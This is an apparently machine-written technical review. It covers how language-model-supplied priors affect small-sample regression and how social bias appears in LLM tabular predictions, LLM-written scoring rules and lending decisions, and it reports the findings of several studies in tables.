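The expected estimate keeps the wrong sign until n = 50. At 16 records, the combined estimate has the wrong sign about 96% of the time. Least squares, which knows nothing about the subject, has it wrong about 21% of the time. In general, the sign changes at

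n = (s² / t²) · (|m| / |β|),

so halving the stated standard deviation quadruples the number of records needed. A modest true effect also takes longer to emerge than a large one. Yes-or-no outcomes carry less information than numbers. With the same guess and true value on the log-odds scale, the wrong sign would last until roughly 200 records.

The formula assumes that the records contain information about the coefficient. If all the labelled patients are men, as in the FeatLLM example, the data can't correct any of the prior's error in the coefficient for sex. Strongly overlapping columns cause a milder version of the same problem, because the data can't easily separate their effects.

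A prior with the wrong sign can nevertheless improve average accuracy. Zou and Liu show that, in this design, a prior gives a lower expected squared error than least squares as long as

n · ((m − β)² − 2t²) ≤ s².

In the example above, that holds only up to three records. But if the guess is +0.2 and the truth is −0.05, with the same t², the left side is negative and the prior helps at every sample size. The expected estimate still has the wrong sign until n = 100. A benchmark that measures only prediction error would score the prior as an improvement, even if the coefficient belonged to a column such as sex or neighbourhood, where the sign matters a great deal.

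### Testing the guesses against data

Much depends on t², which the language model also supplies in AutoElicit. The prior widens when the model's answers to differently phrased prompts disagree. Capstick and colleagues checked for memorised rows and included a private dataset, so simple recall is unlikely to explain their gains. But if the answers share an error, they can still agree closely, and the prior can be both narrow and wrong.

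Zou and Liu studied how often this happens. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a best guess, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for every coefficient, without showing either model any records. Five of the six main problems were diabetes, breast cancer, two versions of a Californian housing dataset and an artificial task with random true coefficients. The sixth used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended.

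For most of these problems, they drew 100 random training samples of each size and compared the language model's prior with several priors that center every coefficient on zero. Some of those priors have widths estimated from the data. The table gives the typical prediction error with 20 training records. The language model was Gemini for New York and Claude for the other three.

| Problem | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Change in error |
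|---|---|---|---|
| New York sales | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California, real | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25% |

The large loss on the real Californian data comes from a few extreme test cases. Without them, Claude's prior was the most accurate, at 0.686 against 0.705. On breast cancer, the result depended on which language model supplied the prior. Claude's prior cut the error in the predicted probabilities from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini's raised it to 0.323.

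Zou and Liu chose their 18 outside problems by fixed rules and used Gemini's guesses for all of them. With 20 records, the guesses improved results by 1.7–7.4% on six problems, worsened them by 9–57% on four, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four problems with worse results were synthetic datasets whose descriptions didn't match the process that generated them, which is an unusually hard test of prior knowledge.

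A dataset on votes per head of population matches the arithmetic above most closely. Gemini's guesses were far too small, and the best alternative used almost no prior. With 20 records, the language model's prior was 8.8% worse than that alternative. With 50, it was 15% worse, because the alternative made better use of the extra records.

The models' stated standard deviations were a poor indication of how wrong their estimates were. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. On breast cancer, Claude's intervals contained 40% of them and Gemini's contained 10%. Zou and Liu also cite a 2026 study by Hobor and colleagues in which the 95% intervals of eleven language models contained the truth only 9–44% of the time.

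### What the guesses depend on

To find the source of the guesses, Zou and Liu replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then returned a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one every time, and Gemini returned means at or near zero on all 28 problems. When the prompt ruled out zero, Gemini's answers had similar patterns of signs. The first coefficient was positive in every answer, the second was negative in 94%, the third was positive in 95%, and the fourth was negative in 83%. These signs matched the true ones about half the time, so the useful information in the original guesses had come from the column names and descriptions.

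The next control gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions. One such prior had an error 10% above that of a wide prior centred on zero. When Zou and Liu kept the real column names and shuffled only the descriptions, the guesses barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. A meaningful name evidently outweighs the description next to it. An organisation that corrects its documentation but leaves a misleading column name in place may therefore correct nothing. (The same controls could serve to audit a list of rules.)

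The models still appear to do more than repeat memorised coefficients. Zou and Liu invented three problems based on known formulas, such as the one for pressure drop in a pipe, and described the setting without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant column a mean of exactly zero, but its magnitudes were poor. Across the study, 98% of the models' guesses were multiples of 0.05.

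The errors are so highly correlated that it is dangerous to treat 20 answers as 20 independent opinions. When Zou and Liu pooled Gemini's answers this way, the share of diabetes coefficients inside the 90% intervals fell from 76% with one answer to 10% with 20, because the intervals narrowed around centres that were still wrong.

A regression coefficient describes the effect of one column with the others held fixed. Much of the shared error arose because the models' guesses tended to reflect how the column relates to the outcome on its own. On the partly simulated Californian data, this mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared error in the guesses. Giving the model all the correlations between columns and telling it to hold the others fixed made almost no difference on the real Californian data.

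Zou and Liu did not study social groups, but the same mistake could bias predictions about them. Suppose income raises a repayment score by 0.5 per standard deviation, group membership has no effect at equal income, and the correlation between membership and income is −0.4. If membership is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. A prior that uses −0.2 as the effect of membership at equal income counts the income difference twice. Before any data arrive, it predicts an association of −0.4 between membership and the score, twice the real one, and gives a member a lower score than a non-member with the same income.

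### Letting the data set the level of trust

If the model's stated confidence is unreliable, the data can determine it instead. Zou and Liu keep the model's guesses but choose the common variance t² under which the observed outcomes are most probable. In an orthogonal design with p coefficients, the solution is simple:

t² = max(0, average of (zⱼ − mⱼ)² over the p coefficients − s²/n).

The adjustment compares the distance between the guesses and the least-squares estimates with the distance that noise alone would cause, and widens the prior if the first distance is larger. On the synthetic dataset with the 57% loss, it reduced the loss to 1.9%. On the artificial task with random coefficients, it cut the harm to about a quarter, but it reduced accuracy by 0.5–2.5% where the guesses were good.

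A single shared variance can let an isolated false belief persist. Suppose the coefficient of −0.2 that the model guesses as +0.4 is the only one. The squared error of 0.36 sets t² to about 0.36, and the expected sign becomes correct after about 6 records. If nine other coefficients have perfect guesses, the average excess is only 0.036. The smaller t² holds the estimate closer to the wrong guess, and the expected sign stays wrong until about 56 records. A separate variance for each coefficient could address this, but it requires more information from each column. In Zou and Liu's tests, separate variances around the language model's guesses never helped significantly.

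Their other safeguard is a robust mixture, which combines the language model's prior with a wide prior centred on zero. Each prior gets more weight if it made the observed outcomes more probable. Across the outside problems, at both 20 and 50 records, the mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best strategy Zou and Liu compared, while a rule that either used the language model's prior alone or ignored it was up to 13.9% worse. But the mixture often can't rule out a bad prior. On the task with random coefficients, the language model's prior still received a weight of about 0.54.

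The diabetes data provide a more troubling example. Zou and Liu flipped the signs of the coefficients in Claude's prior that had the largest true effects. Flipping the first moved the prior closer to the truth, so Claude must have had that sign wrong to begin with. After four flips the prior was much further away, yet the mixture still gave it a weight of 0.98. Its prediction error was 0.906, against 0.989 for the wide prior. The mixture had correctly found the better of the two priors, but it tested only whether the language model's prior beat a very wide one, and a prior with several wrong signs could still do that.

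Both safeguards also depend on the labels being right. Zou and Liu warn that a prior "biased in the same direction as the data is trusted without being unbiased". Suppose a group's true coefficient is zero, but biased records make it look like −0.3, and the language model's guess is also −0.3. Because the guess matches the data, the shared variance stays small and the mixture gives the guess more weight. More records from the same source only strengthen the agreement, as with a validation filter. Zou and Liu therefore advise against using such guesses for any coefficient that bears on fairness unless a domain expert has reviewed the model's stated reasons.

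### Models that do follow contrary labels

Language models can sometimes learn from examples that contradict what they know. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels of text examples in the prompt and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully followed the examples would score 0%. Large models fell well below chance, and the ability to follow flipped labels grew with size. GPT-3 models fell only to chance, so they stopped using their prior knowledge but didn't learn the flipped labels.

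*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, even though that training included no flipped labels. This suggests that a model's resistance to contrary evidence depends partly on how developers train it after pretraining.

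More recent studies of small models seem to disagree. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the paper counts an answer as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The other figures are more informative. With eight flipped examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 47.4%, from 90.4% without examples, and 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. The examples had a large effect but didn't consistently reverse the model's answers.

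In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with seven models of about one billion parameters. On tasks such as detecting hate speech, they replaced each correct answer with the same wrong one each time, in both the examples and the test. Every model did better with flipped examples than with none, and the gains generally grew with the number of examples. Without examples, a model gives the real answers and scores very low on such a test, so it can improve without completely reversing its answers. Wang and colleagues used models without instruction training, whereas most of Krishna Kumar's had received it, which could explain part of the disagreement.

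These four studies used text. For tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki provide some evidence that a current model can follow the data when the names are uninformative. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points with two numerical columns, arranged in patterns such as spirals and checkerboards. Its answers agreed 91–92% of the time with those of simple methods that copy the labels of nearby points. With about 16 columns, though, Claude did no better on most real datasets than a predictor that always chooses the most common class. German Credit has 20 columns, and in a table that wide, a model that can't combine the evidence in the rows has little information to use except the names.

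## Social bias in predictions from tables

If a language model relies on column names when it can't combine the evidence in the rows, names such as "sex", "race" and "age" could introduce social bias into its predictions. An association between a social group and an outcome can be faulty in four ways. More records would correct only one of these faults and would make associations with the other three look better supported.

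### Four kinds of biased association

A false stereotype is a belief in a group difference that doesn't exist. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) gives the example of a generated program that scores job candidates and adds points for gender, not for grades or skills. If men and women with the same grades and skills do the job equally well, the extra points have no basis.

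Sometimes a difference between groups is real but irrelevant to the decision. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) reports that GPT-4 wrote a program for judging employability that favoured candidates aged 30 to 50. People of that age are more likely to have a job than people much younger or older. This helps a statistician estimate employment, but it doesn't justify rejecting a capable applicant of 55.

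A real difference can also result from past injustice. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied housing placements for homeless people. The best predictor of a person's placement was the best placement they had reached before. If a landlord's prejudice kept someone on the street, the record is accurate, but a model that relies on it will pass the disadvantage on.

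Label bias creates a difference that exists only in the records. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) used a school dataset that included both the students' actual outcomes and biased judgements by people who had seen the students' details. They had GPT-5 build a decision tree from the judgements. When they also asked for the tree to be gender-neutral, its accuracy against the actual outcomes rose from 0.831 to 0.855. Ignoring a real difference would normally reduce accuracy, so the gain suggests that the judgements contained prejudice. The evidence is weak, though, because the AUC didn't improve and the results caption names a different dataset.

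| Kind of association | Effect of more records of the same sort | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| False stereotype | Corrects it, if the method lets labels overrule the model | More labels |
| Real difference, misused | Confirms it | Columns that measure the relevant quality directly, or a decision to ignore the group |
| Real difference from past injustice | Confirms it | A different outcome to predict, or fairer treatment in the world |
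| Difference created by label bias | Wrongly confirms it | More accurate outcomes, such as test results in place of opinions |

### Can an accurate association be biased?

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines social bias as an unjustified disparity due to a protected attribute that "should not logically affect the outcome". To be fair by this definition, a program must give the same result for any two people who differ only in that attribute. A prediction that uses the attribute can therefore be biased even if the association it relies on is accurate.

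One objection to ignoring sex is that it carries information about many outcomes, including who earned more than $50,000 in the 1990s, so a predictor that ignores it may make more mistakes. Ignoring sex can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. If women repay more reliably than men with the same finances, a lender that disregards sex will refuse some women who would have repaid.

The usual reply is that a group average does not describe the individual applicant. Lowering a reliable borrower's score because of her group penalizes her for other people's defaults, and refusing her a loan also prevents her from building the credit history that could prove the score wrong.

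Whether using a social attribute in a prediction is justified depends largely on the prediction's purpose. An income estimate in a survey does not give or deny anyone a loan or any other benefit. Doctors use sex to estimate heart risk because an accurate estimate benefits the patient, whereas a lender's accurate predictions mainly benefit the lender. Unlike a definition of bias based only on error, one based on unjustified treatment can take these purposes into account.

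Both sides can still agree that a model is wrong if it exaggerates a real difference.

### GPT-3.5 on income, credit and reoffending

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants and is named after a commercial tool that scores their risk of reoffending. The positive prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend within two years. For comparison, they trained random forests (many decision trees that vote) and small neural networks on the full training data.

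The table gives equal opportunity gaps. A negative number means that women, or African American defendants, fare worse.

| Predictor | Adult, by sex | German Credit, by sex | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | −0.483 | 0.028 | −0.334 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples, sex or race removed | −0.273 | not reported | −0.157 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | −0.271 | 0.003 | −0.214 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 0.037 | 0.170 | 0.077 |
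| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | −0.071 | 0.141 | −0.148 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned with oversampling | −0.226 | 0.088 | −0.166 |
| Small neural network | −0.123 | −0.064 | −0.201 |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 84% of the high-earning men in the Adult dataset but only 36% of the high-earning women. We can calculate from the published rates that it associated sex with income in the right direction but far too strongly. It predicted that 46% of the men and 6.5% of the women in the test data were high earners, when the actual shares were about 30% and 13%. It wrongly marked about 30% of the lower-earning men as high earners, compared with about 2% of the lower-earning women.

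A model's yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate the difference between two groups even when its beliefs don't. Suppose every member of one group has a 49% chance of not reoffending and every member of another has a 61% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, a model that estimates these chances correctly will predict that everyone in the first group reoffends and no one in the second does, so a difference of 12 points becomes one of 100. On COMPAS, where the actual difference was about 12 points, the random forest's predictions differed by 27 points and GPT-3.5's by 42.

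Fifty labelled examples reduced but did not close the gaps on Adult and COMPAS. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on all the labelled records, reduced them more. The fine-tuned model's reported gap on Adult is 0.071, smaller than the neural network's 0.123, but this is inconsistent with its other results. Its accuracy and rate of positive predictions for women imply that it found about 48% of the high-earning women and 61% of the high-earning men. The gap would then be about 0.14, slightly larger than the neural network's.

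Resampling was unreliable. Liu and colleagues duplicated records from the smaller group, a common way to balance training data. On the Adult dataset, this left a gap of 0.226, which by either calculation is well above the gap from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Did the bias come from pretraining?

Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 had inherited its biases from its pretraining text. Their evidence supports part of this conclusion. Without examples, the model could draw only on its training and the prompt. Removing only the "sex" column reduced the gap on the Adult dataset by 0.21, so GPT-3.5 must have learned some association with sex during training.

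The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. The prompts without the sex column still included marital status and a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife", which revealed many people's sex. On COMPAS, one of the columns was the commercial tool's own risk rating, which critics have accused of bias against African Americans. A model that relied on this column would repeat any bias in it, even without a prior belief about race. Adult has also been public since 1996, so GPT-3.5 may have learned the pattern from copies of the dataset rather than from stereotypes in ordinary writing.

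The test with reversed labels doesn't show where the model learned the bias either. On Adult, it reduced the equal opportunity gap to 0.037, which Liu and colleagues took as further evidence of inherent bias. But reversed labels present high earners, most of them men, as low earners, which counteracts the association between men and high income wherever the model learned it. Accuracy also fell, from 0.899 to 0.682 for women and from 0.781 to 0.614 for men.

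On German Credit, reversing the labels instead widened the gap from 0.003 to 0.170, this time in favour of women. The study's text nevertheless states that reversal reduced bias on every dataset. Neither result is strong evidence, because the published rates are consistent with a test set of only 42 women (19 of them good risks) and 63 men (36 good risks). With so few people, a gap of 0.170 has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance. The reported standard deviations don't include this uncertainty because they describe repeated runs on the same people.

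GPT-3.5's near-zero gaps on German Credit without examples don't show that it lacked a bias about women and credit, since a predictor that approves almost everyone will have small gaps even if it is biased. Similarly, in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), small models without instruction training performed at chance on Adult without examples and had negligible racial gaps. Examples made them more accurate and introduced racial gaps in every model. The examples may have taught the models to associate race with income, or made the task clear enough for them to apply associations they already had.

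### Newer models

Such gaps persist in much more capable models. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the Adult records without examples and compared them with the average of four conventional predictors trained on tens of thousands of records. The table shows the absolute gaps by sex.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
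|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.777 | 0.290 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 0.824 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5 | 0.833 | 0.262 | 0.316 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.750 | 0.445 | 0.492 |
| Conventional predictors | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 |

GPT-5 is the most accurate of the five language models, but its equal opportunity gap is more than three times that of the conventional predictors. DeepSeek-v3.2's gap is about as large as the one Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, although the two studies prepared the data differently.

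On other datasets, whether GPT-4o-mini had a larger equal opportunity gap than the conventional predictors depended on the attribute. On COMPAS, its gap was larger by race (0.778 against 0.236) but smaller by sex (0.149 against 0.221). In a dataset of 30,000 credit customers, its gap was larger by sex (0.194 against 0.011) but smaller by age (0.023 against 0.030).

Sixteen random examples cut GPT-4o-mini's gap by sex on Adult to 0.079, slightly below the conventional average. On the credit data, they reduced the gap by sex to 0.028 but increased the gap by age to 0.087 and lowered accuracy from 0.779 to about 0.65. Li and colleagues also flipped the labels of selected examples so that more people from the disadvantaged group had the favourable outcome. On Adult, this left a gap by sex of 0.155, nearly double the gap with random examples, so changing labels is not a dependable way to cancel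 a model's associations.

Balanced test data can make a predictor look fairer than it will be for a lender or hospital, which serves the natural mix of people. Many earlier studies used test sets with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners in each group. When Li and colleagues switched from such a set to one with the natural mix, the average statistical parity gap of eight bias-reduction methods grew by 138%.

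These comparisons favour the conventional predictors, which learned from thousands of labels. An organisation with eight labels can't train such a predictor, and none of the studies compares the language models with a conventional predictor trained on the same eight labels.

### Housing placements after street outreach

Lee and colleagues used real records from a street outreach nonprofit rather than a public benchmark. The records covered 471 people the nonprofit had seen at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict the best placement each person reached by 2021: still on the street, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing. The columns included race, gender, age range, signs of chronic homelessness and the best placement before 2019. Some tests also included a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

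For each of the four possible outcomes, the audit compares how often the predictor correctly identifies it in each group and overall. The table gives the average and largest differences across groups by race and gender. The language models are two versions of Meta's Llama, with 17 and 70 billion parameters.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, no examples | 0.331 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
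| Llama 17B, told that earlier placement matters most | 0.615 | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Llama 70B, no examples | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries and told that earlier placement matters most | 0.686 | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.071 | 0.174 |

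Telling the smaller model to focus on earlier placement nearly doubled its accuracy and widened the differences between groups. Lee and colleagues think unequal access to housing makes earlier placement correlate with race or gender, so emphasising it reinforces historical bias. This is plausible given the history of discrimination by landlords, but the audit didn't test whether discrimination caused the earlier differences.

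The note summaries gave a more hopeful result, lowering the fine-tuned model's average difference from 0.071 to 0.021 while reducing accuracy by less than two points. Lee and colleagues concluded that the language models added no bias from the text beyond what already occurs in tabular prediction.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. The test set was 15% of the data, or about 71 people. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so the test set contained perhaps 14 women, spread over four outcomes. One or two people could account for a large part of the difference of 0.470. The small differences without examples are not evidence of fairness either, because the models that produced them were barely better, or even worse, than random guessing among four answers.

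### Bias from the examples in the prompt

Labelled examples can introduce a bias that the model didn't have. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, studied this by asking four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to invent new records that resembled 20 to 100 examples. They describe the result as a mixture:

generated records ≈ (1 − a) · prior + a · examples as the model reproduces them

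Here the prior is the distribution of records the model generates without examples, and a, which is between 0 and 1, is the influence of the examples.

One experiment varied the share of women who had high incomes in the examples and kept the share for men at one half. In the generated records, the share for women rose almost in proportion, while the share for men stayed close to one half. The effect was stronger with 80 examples than with 20.

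An audit that checks one attribute at a time can also miss a pattern that depends on a combination of attributes. Recasens and colleagues raised the incomes of Black women and white men in the examples and lowered those of white women and Black men. The models reproduced this pattern. Such changes can largely cancel out when all women are compared with all men, or all Black people with all white people.

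Randomly drawn examples can be skewed even if nobody tampers with them. In random draws of 80 genuine Adult records, the share of high earners among married American women exceeded the share among everyone else by 4 to 37 percentage points. Smaller samples vary even more. Suppose half of all men and half of all women repay their loans, and a prompt contains four randomly chosen men and four randomly chosen women. The two groups' repayment rates in the prompt will differ by at least 50 percentage points about 29% of the time.

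The two sources of bias need different remedies. Better examples can remove a skew in the prompt, but a stereotype from pretraining is present before the model sees any example. Changing the number of examples can help distinguish the two sources, since a bias from pretraining should weaken as good examples accumulate, while a bias in the examples should grow stronger. These experiments produced synthetic records rather than predictions, so they don't show how much a skewed prompt would change the decision about a particular applicant.

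### Rules that the model writes

Most of these studies had a language model make a prediction for each row. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, instead asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to write programs that judge credit risk, income or reoffending from named columns, with 100 programs for each dataset and prompt. They then changed only one attribute, such as sex, in each record. They counted a program as biased if this changed the result for more than 10% of people, and they acknowledge that no theory dictates this threshold.

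The table shows the share of programs counted as biased when the model could choose its columns. For the table's last column, GPT-4o first listed the information it would use for the task and then chose from the available columns.

| Dataset and attribute | GPT-4o | Gemini | GPT-4o, after listing what it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Adult, sex | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
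| Adult, marital status | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Adult, race | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

These results are direct evidence that social associations enter the rules that language models write, and that the extent depends heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4o had to use every column of German Credit, the share of its programs biased by sex rose from 21% to 62%. Both models generally avoided race but used sex freely, perhaps because their developers had trained them to be more careful about race. But on COMPAS, a small change in the procedure increased the share of GPT-4o's programs that depended on race from 7% to 80%.

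The swap test can't show which group a program disadvantages or how many qualified people it rejects. It also misses disparities caused by rules that don't use group membership. Suppose 40% of women and 25% of men rent their homes, and renters repay as reliably as owners. A rule that rejects renters approves 60% of women and 75% of men, so both the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap are −0.15. Changing the sex in a record doesn't change the decision, so the rule passes the test. The rule rejects women more often because of a false belief about renters, not a belief about women.

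*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found this mechanism in a related task, in which five language models explained predictions using a list of how much each column had contributed. The models sometimes followed their own expectations about the columns instead of the list and made plausible but false statements. These errors affected some groups more than others because the values that triggered them were more common in those groups. Withholding the protected attributes from the models didn't remove this disparity.

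The closest test of group gaps in model-written rules had more favourable results. Yakushev and colleagues used GPT-5 to build decision trees for the Adult dataset and compared them with trees from a standard algorithm. The standard tree with the highest AUC (0.831, against 0.808 for GPT-5) also had the largest gaps of any version tested, at 0.318 for statistical parity and 0.132 for equal opportunity. GPT-5's trees had smaller gaps even without an instruction to be fair. However, GPT-5 could test its rules on thousands of labelled records. GPT-5's output also included a note that one of its trees began with marital status, which is closely related to sex in this dataset.

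No study appears to have measured equal opportunity gaps in rules that a language model wrote from only a few labels. The evidence from row-by-row prediction is still relevant to such rules, because a model that associates men with high incomes when it predicts can also write that association as a rule. Chen and colleagues' programs show that models do this when they have no labels.

The size of a gap in a language model's predictions on individual rows, such as 0.316 for GPT-5, doesn't estimate the gap that its rules would produce. FeatLLM can give a rule about sex almost no weight if the labels contradict it, and the gap may then shrink or disappear. But a written rule applies to everyone who meets its condition, including people whose other details would have led the language model to a different answer.

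## Proxies and unequal treatment in lending

A rule that rejects renters can exclude more women than men even if it doesn't use sex as an input, as in the earlier example. Housing tenure is then a proxy, a permitted column that carries information about a protected attribute. The law restricts treating people differently based on protected attributes, such as race or sex. Other common proxies in lending are postcodes, surnames and occupations.

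### How a rule that never names race can sort by it

Suppose 1,000 people in a town apply for loans, 200 from a racial minority and 800 from the majority. The South district is home to 70% of the minority applicants and 10% of the majority applicants, and everyone else lives in the North. A lender uses a rule that doesn't include race but rejects all applicants from the South and approves everyone else. It rejects 140 of the 200 minority applicants and 80 of the 800 majority applicants. The approval rates are therefore 30% for the minority and 90% for the majority, a statistical parity gap of −0.60.

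The district is informative because 64% of applicants from the South belong to the minority, compared with 8% of those from the North. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, measures the strength of a proxy with a Bayes factor, which compares how common a value is in the two groups:

B = P(South | minority) / P(South | majority) = 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.

A column counts as a proxy if B for any of its values, or any range of them, reaches a threshold the lender chooses. The district would count at a threshold of 5 but not at 10. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, prefers this measure to a fixed share of group members because small groups almost never reach a fixed share. A share of 95% requires a B of 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants, but 614 for one that makes up 3%.

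Several weak proxies can also combine to predict a protected trait. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict the sex of 30,000 Taiwanese credit customers from the other columns in the data and reached an AUC of up to 0.65. That is better than chance but far from reliable, and it doesn't show that a credit predictor would use the information.

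### Predicting repayment, or only race

A proxy may still tell a lender something about repayment. The table gives repayment rates in two versions of the town.

| Borrowers | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, South | 80% | 80% |
| Minority, North | 80% | 90% |
| Majority, South | 90% | 80% |
| Majority, North | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone in the South | 84% | 80% |
| Everyone in the North | 89% | 90% |

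People in the South repay less often in both versions, so a lender that sees only districts and repayments can't tell the versions apart. In version 1, the district predicts repayment only because it reveals race, so it adds nothing once the lender knows the borrower's race. This matches a US Federal Reserve definition of a proxy that Sharma cites. In version 2, something about the South itself lowers repayment, perhaps the closure of a large employer, and race adds nothing once the lender knows the district. The lender then has a business reason to look at the district, although past discrimination may have helped make the South poorer.

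Comparing approval rates between groups doesn't distinguish the two versions either. Among applicants who would repay, the rule approves 30% of the minority and 90% of the majority in version 1, and 33% and 91% in version 2. To find out which version applies, the lender has to compare members of the same group across districts. A lender with eight labels can't do this, because it would need about 100 minority borrowers in each district for a difference between 80% and 90% to reach twice its standard error.

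A rule from a language model may fit neither version. The model can write a rule that counts "lives in the South" against an applicant because of the column's name or the district's reputation, even if people there repay as reliably as everyone else.

The resulting errors can favor a group one would expect them to hurt. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans from an online platform whose underwriting model used neither race nor sex. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have earned similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3–8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Coots and colleagues attribute these gaps to the platform's model, which they found overestimated risk for women and underestimated it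 for Black borrowers. The platform withheld its risk score, so they checked its estimates with their own model, trained on the same columns.

### The same applicant in two neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a neighbourhood's racial make-up changes a language model's decision about the same applicant. The audit started with real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had denied. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to report such applications and the reasons for denying them.

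Each application came from a census tract (a small statistical neighbourhood) where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. Agarwal and colleagues matched each application with a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar income level. This produced 8,373 counterfactual pairs from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas.

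The prompt gave the applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, and the loan's amount, purpose, type and loan-to-value ratio. The two versions of each application differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population. The model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reasons. Agarwal and colleagues ran both versions of every application through four small open models with four prompts each, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

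Three prompts added an instruction against bias. One reminded the model to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another told it to ignore the neighbourhood, and the third gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how much more often each model denied the minority-tract version, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore neighbourhood | Reminder of the law | Cast as examiner |
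|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Without an added instruction, Llama-3.1-8B had a statistically significant gap in denial rates in all 15 combinations. The largest was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it denied about 55% of the minority-tract versions and 34% of the White-tract versions. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, the same model with extra training on financial text, had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen in 11. Mistral had significant gaps in only two, both below 2.5 points.

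### Unequal reasons for the same denial

Agarwal and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which the model had denied both versions. The stated reasons often differed even though the applicant and the decision were the same. Mistral, which showed almost no gap in its decisions, gave significantly more reasons for the minority-tract version in 12 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the White-tract versions.

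Some of these reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 combinations, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical and the prompt had no information about house prices, which might have worried a cautious lender. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority tracts in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history. In Hispanic areas of Georgia, it also cited insufficient cash for 50% of the minority-tract versions (18 of 36) and 19% of the White-tract versions (7 of 36), but this difference is uncertain because there were only 36 pairs.

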